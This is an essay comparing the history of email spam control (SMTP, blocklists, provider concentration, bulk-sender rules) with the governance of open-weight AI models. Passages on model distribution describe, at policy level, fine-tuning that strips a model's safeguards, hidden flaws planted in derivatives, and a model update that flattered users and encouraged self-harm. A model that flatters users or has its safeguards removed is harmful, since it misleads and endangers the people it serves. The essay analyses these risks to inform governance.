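# What email spam control can teach about governing open-weight AI models

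## How email is delivered and how open-weight models spread

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to advertise or to defraud. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can send it, and no central authority decides who may. Email became usable anyway because the companies and volunteers who run mail servers found ways to keep most spam away from readers. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise a similar problem. Some people use them to do harm, many people copy and alter them, and no central authority decides who may publish one. These similarities raise the question of whether the methods that worked on spam would also work on models.

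Few people have published on what email spam control can teach about governing open-weight AI models. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare spam filters with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws lessons from American spam law for American AI law. Neither covers models that anyone can download, so applying the history of email to those models is mostly inference. How far that inference holds depends on how similar the two systems are, starting with how messages and models get from one person to another.

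### One message, from sender to inbox

Suppose Ana, who has a mailbox at example.org, writes to Ben at example.net. Her mail program passes the message to her provider's outgoing mail server. That server looks up example.net in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, to find where to deliver the message. The domain's owner has published a "mail exchanger" (MX) record there, which names one or more receiving servers and gives each a preference number. A further lookup gives each server's numerical address. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for mail delivery, requires the sending server to try the receiving server with the lowest preference number first. If the sending server cannot get through, it queues the message and tries again later.

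The two servers then exchange commands and replies in an order set by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Ana's server opens a connection, and Ben's server replies with code 220, or with 554 if its operator wants no mail from that machine. Ana's server identifies itself and sends a MAIL command, which gives a return address for error reports. It then sends a RCPT command with Ben's address. Ben's server replies with 250 if the address is acceptable, or with 550 if, for example, the mailbox doesn't exist. Finally, Ana's server sends a DATA command, followed by the text of the message and a line containing only a full stop. If Ben's server then replies with 250, it has accepted responsibility for the message, and the standard requires Ben's provider to either deliver it or report the failure.

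Ben's provider can refuse the message at any of these stages, and it has more information at each one. At the start it has only the numerical address of the connecting machine, which is hard to fake because replies have to reach it. Blocklists, the shared lists of abusive senders, began with these addresses. After the MAIL command the provider also has a claimed sender, and after DATA it has the whole text. If it refuses, the message stays with Ana's server, which notifies her. The provider can also accept the message and file it in Ben's spam folder without Ana being told. Or it can accept the message and discard it. Klensin allows this but calls it "extremely dangerous", since people expect mail either to arrive or to come back.

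A server needs no one's approval to refuse mail. Klensin describes it as a well-established principle that a server may do so "for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site". He also warns that if sites use this right too freely, email will no longer reach everybody.

### Why anyone could claim any address

SMTP has two places for the sender's address, and the original design checked neither. Only the servers handle the return address in the MAIL command, while the recipient sees the "From" line inside the message. The two need not match, just as the return address on an envelope need not match the letterhead inside. A spammer could connect directly to the recipient's server, give the address of the recipient's bank in both places, and have the message accepted. Klensin wrote that even fairly casual users could do this, and that mail "inherently cannot be authenticated"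 at the level of the servers that carry it.

Letting senders enter any address made sense in August 1982, when *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) set out the original standard, though it looks like negligence now. The internet was tiny, and Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* argues that it was reasonable to put reliability ahead of security. The freedom was also useful because an assistant could send mail in an employer's name, and a mailing list could direct error reports to its manager. As late as 2008, Klensin thought that efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses were "largely misguided" and preferred digital signatures on the messages themselves.

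The main checks the mail industry has added are SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards that let a receiver verify that mail comes from the domain it names. The underlying protocol has hardly changed. Klensin's (2025) draft revision of it, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, describes the same delivery model. The IETF, which sets internet standards, announced the revision's approval in a *Protocol Action* notice.

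### From the "Green Card" posting to workable control

The first famous piece of spam appeared on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement about the US green card lottery to more than 5,500 of its groups. A year later, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts, the US government let private companies take over NSFNET, a publicly funded network at the core of the early internet, and dropped its rule against commercial use. Bulk advertising soon became an everyday part of email.

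In Gamba and colleagues' account, server administrators started with their own keyword filters and then pooled what they knew in shared blocklists. Spammers had been sending through open relays, mail servers that forward mail from anyone to anyone and so help hide where it came from. From the mid-2000s they moved to botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Symantec (2008) estimated that botnets were sending as much as 90% of spam by 2008. The US Congress passed the federal CAN-SPAM Act in 2003, but the security company MX Logic found that 97% of spam violated it in 2004. Meanwhile, the big mailbox providers, which receive and store mail for users, trained software on huge volumes of messages to tell spam from ordinary mail.

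Spam was at its worst around 2009 and 2010, when it made up more than eight in every ten emails, though the companies that measured it disagree about the exact peak. The security company Kaspersky put the peak in 2009, at 85.2% of all email, according to SCCyberworld's *Spam in 2011 less is more dangerous* (2012). MessageLabs, a mail-filtering business that Symantec owned, found spam still rising in 2010, to a yearly average of 89.1% and a high of 92.2% in August, as the SANS Internet Storm Center reported. Kaspersky works from the mail of its own clients and partners plus whatever its traps catch, so a company with different clients will get a different number.

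The share then fell to a yearly average of 82.2% in 2010 and 80.26% in 2011, by Kaspersky's count. Kaspersky attributed the fall partly to police and industry action against botnets and partly to spammers sending smaller, better-aimed mailings. In 2012 the average dropped to 72.1%. By then, Professional Security reported, Kaspersky thought the main cause was that almost every mail system, even the free ones, had a spam filter, while legal online advertising had become cheap enough to draw some customers away from spammers. The newest yearly figure, from Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*, is 44.99% of all email sent worldwide. It includes scams, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malicious software as well as plain advertising (Kaspersky, 2026).

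Spammers did not give up when botnets were closed and filters improved. MessageLabs estimated 107 billion spam messages a day for 2009, according to Campus Technology's *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage* (2009), and Issues in Science and Technology gives a recent estimate of 160 billion. These figures come from different estimators and should be trusted only loosely. But if they are even roughly comparable, spam grew by about half while its share of traffic fell by about half, because other mail grew much faster, from something like 15 billion messages a day to nearly 200 billion.

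People now see less spam than they used to. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in December 2024, and Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives the volume as nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. These are Google's own figures, and a provider can count the spam it missed only if a user reports it or a later check finds it, so the true blocking rate is probably somewhat lower. But the decline is not in much doubt. Gamba and colleagues, who criticize how the large providers came to govern email, agree that inbox spam at those providers is far below its level in the mid-2000s.

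A fair name for this state of affairs is workable control. Abusers still send enormous quantities, little of it reaches the people they aim at, and most honest senders can still use the system. It is a modest standard. Nobody has stopped spam at the source, and the small part that gets through can do a lot of damage, because skilled criminals have moved from bulk advertising to targeted fraud. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026). When someone on a mailing list about internet history wondered why spam still exists despite all the authentication technology, Dave Crocker, who wrote an early standard for the format of email, had a short answer. "Because there are still bad actors," wrote Crocker, in *Why is there (still) spam...?*

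### One model, from developer to laptop

An AI language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. Software runs the model over a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate component.

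A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on machines it controls, and users send their requests there. The developer can then watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts and change the model whenever it likes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version for everyone who used the model through OpenAI.

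OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 120 billion parameters. The developer of an open-weight model uploads its files to a model hub, a site where people upload, describe and download models. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gave its size as more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, with over 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors. Most of those models are not separate inventions, because an altered version of a model usually gets its own page and one popular release can account for a great many entries.

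People alter models mainly by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a volunteer might improve its Welsh. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model has already learned most of what the new task requires. The result is a derivative, a new file with slightly different weights that its maker can also upload. Others then fine-tune the derivative, or merge two derivatives by combining their weights. Casper and colleagues point out that this chain often crosses national borders and involves so many people that it is hard to work out who is accountable when a model does harm. Anyone in the chain can also plant a hidden flaw that later derivatives inherit.

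Fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards as easily as it teaches the model a new language. A model trained on examples of complying with harmful requests soon complies with them, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users who have the weights can also leave out any filter meant to run alongside the model. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, but Casper and colleagues think these methods can at most make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. With enough data and effort, a determined user can undo the safeguards of any model.

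Compression can make a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. In a common format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes, more than such a laptop can comfortably hold in memory. Quantization, the usual method of compression, rounds each weight to a coarser value that needs fewer bits. At four bits per weight the same model fills 4 gigabytes and runs on the laptop, with some loss of quality. It works without an internet connection, and neither its developer nor the hub can see what the user asks it to do.

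Few individuals own a machine with enough fast memory to hold the largest open-weight models, since a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. People who want to use such a model mostly turn to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. The provider handles every request, so it can monitor use and cut off abusers much as the developer of a private model can. But the provider's customers can use the same weights through a competitor or on hardware they rent themselves.

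No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A hub can delete the page, and Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model from service can make it much harder to get, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The number of users is unclear, since one company's servers may fetch the same files repeatedly. More broadly, no one has a good picture of where open-weight models go or what people do with them. This matters more as the models improve, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best private ones by only six to twelve months.

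### How often each system needs someone's cooperation

One difference between the two designs could determine how much of the experience with email applies to open-weight models. This is an inference from how the designs work, and no study has tested it directly.

An email is delivered only if the recipient's provider accepts it. A spammer who gets a message through on Monday has to connect again to send another on Tuesday, and by then the provider may have received enough complaints to refuse. A filter can therefore react late and be wrong fairly often but still work, because a spammer makes money only by sending in bulk and has to get past the filter millions of times.

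A user needs someone else's cooperation at most once to get a model file. After that they can run the model as often as they like, alter it and pass it on, and no intermediary gets another chance to refuse. The file doesn't have to come from a hub, since a friend can supply a copy on a portable drive. If Hugging Face takes down a dangerous model after a week, it stops later downloads from its own site but doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A mailbox provider that takes a week to recognise a spammer lets through a week of spam, but the spammer can't use those deliveries to make more.

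The contrast with email is weaker when someone uses a model through an inference provider, because they need that company's cooperation for each request. Anyone who wants next year's better model will also need somebody to publish it and somebody to host it, because old copies don't improve by themselves. How much protection this gives depends on the harm. Hubs and providers will still have a chance to refuse if an attack requires a future model, but existing copies that can write a convincing scam letter today will still be able to write one in five years.

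## The view that independent operators can govern by refusing abusers

An email is delivered only if the receiving server accepts it, so anyone who runs a server has some power over spammers. On one account, spam came under control mainly because administrators used that power. Nobody was in charge, but each administrator decided whose mail to accept, told the others what they had learned, and refused to deal with networks that helped spammers. As a result, on this account, spam became more expensive to send and reached fewer people.

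There is a strong case for letting independent operators govern by refusing abusers. An administrator in Oslo can refuse mail from a server in Texas without a treaty, a court order or even the sender's real name. If she refuses the wrong server, her own users complain, and servers elsewhere still accept its mail. She can also respond to a new spamming trick within hours, while a legislature might take years. If the same approach worked for open-weight models, hubs and inference providers could limit misuse through their own rules without waiting for governments to agree.

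### The boycott of open relays

In the 1990s the owner of an open relay seldom meant to help the spammers who sent mail through it. But closing the relay took work, and the spam mostly bothered other people, so the owner had little reason to hurry.

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), a California nonprofit that the engineer Paul Vixie developed and led, gave owners a reason. David Post, a law professor at Temple University, called it "a kind of group boycott" in *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* (2000). MAPS managers kept a Realtime Blackhole List of internet addresses that, to their knowledge, had sent spam. They also listed networks that allowed open relaying or provided "spam support services". *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) explains that these services included hosting a web page advertised in spam, so a company could be listed without sending any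 spam itself.

Internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect people to the internet, could subscribe to the list for free and use it to refuse mail. Post gives the example of his own university, Temple. If Temple subscribed and MAPS listed an ISP called XYZ, Temple could delete all mail between XYZ's customers and people at Temple. Most of those customers would have done nothing wrong, but they would complain to XYZ, which could end the blocking by closing its relay. The boycott's power came largely from this pressure on innocent people, which also caused much of the hostility to it.

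MAPS was well enough known by December 1998 to attract public criticism, and by 2000 many other groups were also fighting spam. The Open Relay Behavior Modification System (ORBS) focused on finding and listing open relays. Volunteers maintained two other prominent blocklists, Spamhaus and SpamCop, which any mail operator could use. Gamba and colleagues say these early lists had relatively transparent criteria and that a listed sender could contest the decision. Post also mentions groups that forwarded complaints to the right administrator, taught administrators how to reduce spam, or lobbied for laws against it. No group had authority over the others, and an ISP could follow as many as it liked.

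Open relays lost their importance once spammers moved to botnets in the mid-2000s. It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. Refusing mail from open relays made them less useful, but botnets would have attracted spammers anyway, because they offered a huge supply of fresh IP addresses at other people's expense. Spam's share of email kept rising until about 2009 or 2010, so the loss of the relays did not bring spam under control.

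### Vigilantes or activists

Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, attacked the boycott in a column in the Industry Standard on December 31, 1998. He called its organizers "vigilantes" and members of the "self-righteous spam police", in passages that Post quotes. He objected that a few private individuals were setting rules about relaying, which affect how email works for everyone. He wanted people to decide such rules collectively, in a setting where they could dissent without punishment, but he admitted that no such setting existed online. "We know this, but we don't know what could replace it," he wrote of the existing way of making policy.

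Lessig gave the full argument in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Software controls what people can do online much as laws and walls do elsewhere, so choosing a design means choosing among values. He thought such choices belonged to politics. If citizens left them to the market, he expected companies to build a fairly uniform system of control that nobody had voted for.

Post answered in a review of the book that the vigilantes could just as easily be called activists, and that their uncoordinated, bottom-up methods seemed to him a perfectly reasonable way to make policy. He agreed that designs contain values but didn't accept that people must therefore choose them collectively. English also shapes how its speakers live and think, he argued, yet hardly anyone wants a ministry to plan it. He also saw little sign that commerce was making the internet uniform, and he asked what would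 restrain the collective power Lessig hoped to create.

The comparison with English is weaker than it looks. Someone who dislikes a new word can avoid it and still be understood, but a customer of a blocked ISP could not opt out of the blocklist, because the ISPs at the other end decided whether to use it. Post's argument about competition is better. If MAPS was one list among many, and ISPs could drop it whenever they liked, it would lose subscribers by listing carelessly. This works only while there are real alternatives, and Post acknowledged in a footnote that markets in which everyone gains from using the same system can end up with a single winner.

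Later events support Lessig's worry, though not his choice of target. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group is now the main industry body coordinating work against email abuse. Gamba and colleagues report that it restricts membership and keeps its proceedings private, so many senders can't take part in discussions that affect whether their mail arrives. The early blocklist operators had at least argued about their rules in public forums.

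### Refusal as a form of government

Johnson, Crawford and Palfrey (2004), in *The Accountable Internet*, turned the administrators' practice into a general theory. They argued that people hand the use of force to a state partly because a strong attacker can break down a door, whereas nobody can force a message through a server that refuses it. Because "any exchange of bits requires mutual consent" online, people can protect themselves from unwanted messages without a central authority if they can identify the senders.

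Johnson and colleagues considered two kinds of central authority and rejected both. A single global operator could easily stop spam, just as America Online could prevent a subscriber from sending 10,000 unsolicited messages to other members. But people who disliked the operator's rules could not leave for a better internet, as subscribers could leave America Online. An elected world body would have the same problem, and its voters would share too few values to accept one set of rules. Johnson and colleagues preferred what they called the "peer production of governance", in which each person decides whom to connect to, or lets an employer or ISP decide, and the combined effect resembles a rule. People whom nearly everyone refuses become outcasts, but they can return by regaining trust one connection at a time.

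Johnson and colleagues wanted to go much further than MAPS. Mail servers accepted messages from strangers unless they had a reason to refuse. Under the proposal, people would accept messages only from senders who had earned their trust, perhaps through a friend's recommendation, and ISPs would connect only to networks that took proper security measures. The switch was never complete, since strangers can still email each other. But the use of reputation did spread, and Lawfare describes it as one of the key mechanisms that people fighting email abuse rely on.

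Refusal was not yet working very well when Johnson and colleagues were writing. They cite a Microsoft figure from January 2004 that 83% of messages to Hotmail accounts were spam, or about 2.5 billion of the 3 billion that arrived each day. They attributed this to servers being unable to reliably identify senders, which let a spammer whom everyone had refused come back under another name. They expected new authentication tools to fix this within several years. The explanation is sensible, but it makes the paper a forecast of how refusal might succeed, and the paper shouldn't count as evidence that it already had.

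They still saw a role for governments. Palfrey argued in his *Submission to the Workshop on Internet Governance* (2004) that states should defer to peer governance wherever it can work and turn to something more centralized only as a second option. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors accepted that police may have to deal with people who break into computers or abuse children. They also conceded that courts are better than ISPs at punishing only the guilty, because an ISP might block a whole domain over a few bad customers. They hoped competition would push ISPs toward more precise filters.

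### The people who knew each other

In practice, administrators relied heavily on personal acquaintance, although the theory describes operators who decide separately. In *Risky Business*, Mathew and Cheshire (2017) examined how security professionals handle spam and the related problems of address hijacking, in which a network claims internet addresses that belong to another, and DNS spoofing, in which an attacker gives false answers to the lookups that tell computers where to connect. They found that effective security depends on trust between people within professional communities, and they argue that technical safeguards alone are not enough.

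The study was ethnographic, examining the everyday practices and relationships of the people who do the work. According to Gamba and colleagues, it traces how a small group of administrators first coordinated through mailing lists, conferences and direct contact with network operators. More formal blocklist procedures and industry forums came later.

Knowing one another would help administrators decide which spam reports to trust. An anonymous report might come from a competitor who wants to harm the accused network, whereas an administrator can judge a report from someone she has worked with for years. She may also be able to phone a colleague at the offending network and get the problem fixed without blocking anyone. An ethnography is a good way to discover such habits, but it can't establish how much spam they prevented.

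A campaign against spoofing, the sending of internet traffic under a false source address, is a better test of community pressure. Spoofing had troubled network engineers for more than thirty years. Researchers usually blame commercial incentives for the failure to fix such problems, because a company that fixes its own network may mainly benefit others. *Peer(ing) Pressure* (Collier and Clayton, 2024) describes how the engineering community got around those incentives and made real progress. Operators can therefore sometimes get each other to act without a law or a payment. But the paper calls the campaign a "rare" success, which suggests that a governance plan shouldn't count on another.

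Independently run social networks give another reason for caution. Christine Lemmer-Webber worked on ActivityPub, a standard that lets these networks exchange messages. In *Possible routes for distributed anti-abuse systems* (2017), she asked whether they could protect people from abuse and answered "not reliably yet". She thought shared blocklists were a decent first step but wouldn't get very far, partly because trolls might attack whoever maintained them. One huge server could screen content for everybody, but she wrote that there would then be little point in having a decentralized network.

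### Separate rules for each company that handles a model

The nearest counterpart for open-weight models is a division of labor among the companies and individuals who handle them. In April 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the software-hosting company GitHub held a workshop on how to divide that work. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides it among four groups. Model providers develop and release a model, adapters fine-tune it, hosting services make it available, and application developers build products with it.

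The Partnership illustrates the idea with sexual images made of someone without their consent. The model's provider can screen such material out of the training data. Providers and adapters can add filters, a hosting service can ban models built to produce these images, and an application developer can let users report them. Social media companies can then limit the spread of whatever gets through. The workshop produced 15 such measures to prevent, detect or respond to misuse.

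None of this requires a central authority, but each group has to do its part. The Partnership warns that necessary work can be left undone, because the groups have different incentives and don't always know what the others have done. Some measures are also weak on their own. For example, a provider can forbid harmful uses in its license but may be unable to enforce the ban against someone who runs the model privately. With a closed model, one company may do nearly all of these jobs, which makes it easier to know whom to blame.

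The managers of MAPS punished networks that tolerated spammers, even when those networks sent no spam themselves. Inference providers might similarly refuse every model from a publisher who repeatedly released models with their safeguards removed, or large companies might stop using a hub that hosted such models. A hub with many business customers would probably give in, but a small site that existed to distribute these models would have few respectable customers to lose.

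Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, raise a more basic objection. Most plans for governing AI assume that a regulator can find the responsible company or person and order it to change something. This can fail because nobody can identify the person responsible, which Hu and Rong call an accountability gap, or because the person is known but has no power over the running system, which they call an incapacitation gap. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service on the Ethereum blockchain. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running.

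Hu and Rong argue that AI is moving in this direction at several levels. A small desktop computer can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, where no cloud company can see it. Akash and io.net run markets in which anyone can offer or rent computing power. The company Prime Intellect has trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world that anyone could contribute. Hu and Rong think these options matter even if most people don't use them, because an operator under pressure from a cloud company only has to be able to move.

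The accountability gap is less damaging to the email approach than it first appears, because an administrator can block a spammer without knowing who the spammer is. Johnson and colleagues accepted pseudonyms as long as receivers could verify them. Refusal fails when the abuser doesn't need anything from the people who refuse, as with someone who already has a capable model on a home computer.

The difference between messages and model files also affects how many operators have to take part for a boycott to work. As administrators closed or blocked open relays, the few that remained became less valuable because any server could refuse their mail, and the last one would have been almost useless. But if every hub except one removed a model, anyone who wanted it could still download a perfect copy from the last. A boycott may deter casual users by making that hub harder to find or more expensive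 to run, but it can't degrade the file.

Hu and Rong would build limits into the technical systems that AI runs on, so that some actions are impossible whether or not the operator agrees. They recognize that whoever designs those limits will hold a lot of power, and they want the public to be able to see and challenge the designers' decisions. Lessig made much the same demand of the people who ran the blocklists.

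### What refusal depends on

Johnson and colleagues set out several conditions for their accountable internet. Receivers must be able to verify who is sending. Users need a choice of ISPs, and ISPs may have to disclose what they filter, so that customers can leave one that blocks too much or too little. Enough senders must also adopt authentication to make it reasonable to refuse mail from the rest. Johnson and colleagues expected this to happen quickly once two or three large ISPs took part. That is in tension with the idea that independent operators govern the system, because a few big companies would decide whether authentication becomes the norm.

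These conditions concern messages, and applying them to models is an inference. Competition among hubs, for instance, would let a publisher wrongly banned by one hub move to another, which is the protection Post and Johnson and colleagues wanted, but it would also let a rightly banned publisher do the same.

Partnership on AI's plan depends on known organizations that are willing to cooperate. Hubs and large inference providers mostly fit that description, and there are few enough of them that their security staff can know one another, as the early mail administrators did. But Hugging Face has millions of users, and a person who adapts a model may be a stranger with a new account and no reputation to lose.

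The hardest condition to meet is that the potential victim must have a chance to refuse. To the objection that wrongdoers could simply connect to each other, Johnson and colleagues replied that most wrongs are wrong because of their effect on unwilling victims, and that people who could shut out harmful material would suffer little from it. This reasoning holds for spam, because the person who receives it is the person it annoys. When a model's safeguards have been removed, the publisher and the user both want the exchange, and the victim of the resulting fraud has no part in it. The victim's mailbox provider may still refuse the fraudulent message, but it can't control who gets the model.

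## The view that large companies brought spam under control

The same history also supports a competing view, that a few large companies were mostly responsible for bringing spam under control. Volunteers with blocklists made spamming harder, but spam's share of email kept rising until Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled a large part of the world's mail. These companies saw enough messages to train good filters and had so many users that senders had to accept their terms. If this view is right, anyone who wants to limit the misuse of open-weight models should look for companies with similar power over publishers, and model hubs are the obvious candidates.

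The timing fits this view fairly well. Gamba and colleagues say that email became concentrated faster from the early 2010s, and spam's share of traffic began to fall at about the same time. But police and industry were also closing botnets in those years, so we can't tell from the dates alone what mattered most. The view is more convincing because there is a clear reason why size would improve a filter.

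### Why more mail makes a better filter

Most large spam filters use a classifier, software that learns from examples to separate spam from ordinary mail. Users supply many of the examples when they report a message as spam or move one out of the spam folder. The classifier uses them to estimate how strongly a phrase, a link or a sending domain indicates spam. A link that has appeared in 2,000 spam messages and no ordinary ones is close to proof, while a link that has appeared in only two spam messages is weak evidence because that could be a coincidence.

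Suppose a spammer sends a new advertisement to one mailbox in every 10,000, and 1% of the recipients report it. A provider with 2.5 billion users, roughly Gmail's size in 2024, would receive 250,000 copies and up to 2,500 reports. It could start blocking the advertisement after the first few dozen reports. A company that runs a mail server for 1,000 employees would probably receive no copies. If one did arrive, the company's filter would have no earlier copies to compare it with, and the same would be true of later campaigns.

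A large volume of mail helps providers most against spammers who change each message slightly. Gamba and colleagues report that classifiers trained on many customers' mail dealt with these messages better than keyword rules and blocklists did, and that the advantage grew as the big providers accumulated data. Honest senders can benefit too, since a provider that has handled a charity's newsletter for years has good reason to trust the next issue.

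In principle, small operators could get the same benefit by pooling their data, and they already shared lists of abusive addresses. But people's emails are private, and Gamba and colleagues note that European data protection law limits how services share and keep information about senders' reputations. One large company can learn from its own users' mail much more easily than many small operators can combine theirs.

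Gamba and colleagues deny that good filtering requires central control. They point to ad blocking, where volunteers maintain public lists of advertising domains. uBlock Origin, a browser extension that uses such lists, blocks a far wider range of advertisements on Firefox than Google's built-in filter does on Chrome. The comparison is less helpful for email, because anyone can find advertising domains by visiting web pages, while outsiders can't read the mail that a filter has to classify. But Gamba and colleagues are right that the history doesn't settle whether concentration made filtering better. Inboxes improved as filtering became concentrated, and there is no comparison case in which it stayed dispersed.

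### How concentrated email has become

Finding out who handles a domain's mail is hard because the server name in its MX record can mislead. The record for gsipartners.com, for example, listed a server under the domain's own name, but Google ran it. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) therefore also examined the greetings and security certificates that mail servers present when another machine connects.

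Researchers followed 93,538 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2017 to 2021. The five largest companies handled mail for 40.1% of these domains at the start and 49.0% at the end, when Google had 28.5% and Microsoft 10.8%. The share of domains that ran their own servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Two of the top five, Proofpoint and Mimecast, mainly filter mail before passing it to the customer's own server, so an organization can buy filtering that draws on pooled data while still hosting its own mailboxes.

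Newer figures show the same trend. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports that in July 2026 Google received mail for 21.8% of popular domains with an MX record and Microsoft for 16.8%. Their combined share was 38.6%, compared with about 24% in a similar count from November 2019. The share of domains with their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%. Berezin classifies domains by the mail server's name, and so would count gsipartners.com as running its own. This may be why these figures for self-hosting are so much higher than those of Liu and colleagues.

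Counting domains gives a small bakery's domain the same weight as gmail.com. In *Who is "really" running email?*, Toorop instead counted lookups of mail servers at Quad9, a public DNS service. Microsoft's Outlook servers accounted for 14.6%, Google's for 11.1% and Yahoo's for 7.8%, while 59.5% went to servers outside the top six. By this measure, email is much less concentrated. However, a sending server can reuse one lookup for many messages to the same provider, so the method probably understates the largest providers' share.

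An online shop cares most about where its customers have their mailboxes. Postmastery's *Delivery Benchmark Q3 2025* (2025) gives Google a share of 42.1% among the senders it covers, Yahoo 17.4% and Microsoft's two services 21.7%. These figures come from the company's own sample, and a sample of banks or universities would look different. But a shop with a similar mailing list would be unable to email about two in five of its customers if Gmail refused its mail.

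Concentration also lets one company's engineering decisions change much of email at once. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports scans from August and September 2026 that looked for mail servers supporting encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Google accounted for about 87% of the domains whose receiving servers supported it. Microsoft's servers showed no support, so its customers' domains did not have it.

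### Stopping spam at the sender's end

Internet service providers (ISPs) could act before spam reached a mailbox provider. A port is a number that tells a computer which service a connection is for. Liu and colleagues explain that mail servers normally use port 25 to pass messages to each other, while a person's mail program usually logs in to its own provider and submits new messages through port 587. A home computer therefore seldom has a legitimate reason to contact a stranger's server on port 25, but an infected computer in a botnet does so constantly because it can deliver spam there without logging in.

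Many ISPs now block outgoing connections on port 25 from home customers. An infected computer then has to send its spam through a server that requires an account, and the company that runs the server can limit or close that account. The block doesn't affect most customers, though it is a nuisance for the few who want to run a mail server at home. The ISP also doesn't have to decide what counts as spam. It is uncertain how much the block has reduced spam, because filters were improving and police were closing botnets during the same period.

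Port 25 blocking has no obvious counterpart for models. Mail between servers has its own port, but a model file usually travels over the same encrypted web connections as films and software updates. An ISP could block a whole hub, but it couldn't easily pick out one model.

### The rules for bulk senders

The large mailbox providers showed their power when they set conditions for bulk senders. Google and Yahoo announced theirs on October 3, 2023, according to AutoSPF, a vendor of authentication tools, and the rules took effect on February 1, 2024. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo gave no minimum but said it would follow Google's criteria, according to *Google and Yahoo's New Email Requirements and Recommendations* (Dyba, 2024).

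Bulk senders had to adopt three authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The domain in the visible "From" line had to match the one that SPF or DKIM had verified. Marketing messages needed a one-click way to unsubscribe. Senders also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, or three per thousand messages. According to Google's FAQ, which Sophos reproduces, senders above this rate could not get help with delivery problems.

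Google tightened enforcement in stages. Non-compliant senders at first got temporary errors, which gave them time to fix their systems. According to the FAQ, gradual rejections would start in April 2024, and Google would not enforce the DMARC and unsubscribe rules before June. DMARCguard's *Gmail & Yahoo Bulk-Sender Readiness* dates the change to permanent rejection for repeat offenders to November 27, 2025, with Yahoo following in early 2026. DMARCguard has an interest in making the rules sound severe because it offers compliance checks, but if its dates are right, even repeat offenders had almost two years to comply.

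Microsoft introduced similar requirements for high-volume senders to Outlook's consumer accounts in May 2025. In a comment on *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, Microsoft's post about the rules, one user complained that a ticket company's verification message never reached a personal address that forwards to Outlook. The user blamed the rules. This is plausible because forwarding can break SPF, but nobody had established the cause.

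Companies that sell email services report that many senders responded to the Google and Yahoo rules. In a survey by Mailgun, 49.5% of senders who knew about the rules said they had made specific changes because of them. That figure leaves out senders who didn't know about the rules, and some of those who changed nothing may have already complied. The survey also didn't measure how much more mail passed authentication.

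The best independent evidence comes from the DMARC records that domains publish. Berezin found a clear step up in the number of domains with a record after the 2024 rules, and counted 458,467 in July 2026. A domain's owner uses a DMARC record to tell receivers how to handle mail that fails the checks: do nothing, treat it as suspicious, or reject it. Google and Yahoo required only the first, and just 46.9% of the domains with a record fully enforced anything stronger. That share had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, contained only a request to do nothing.

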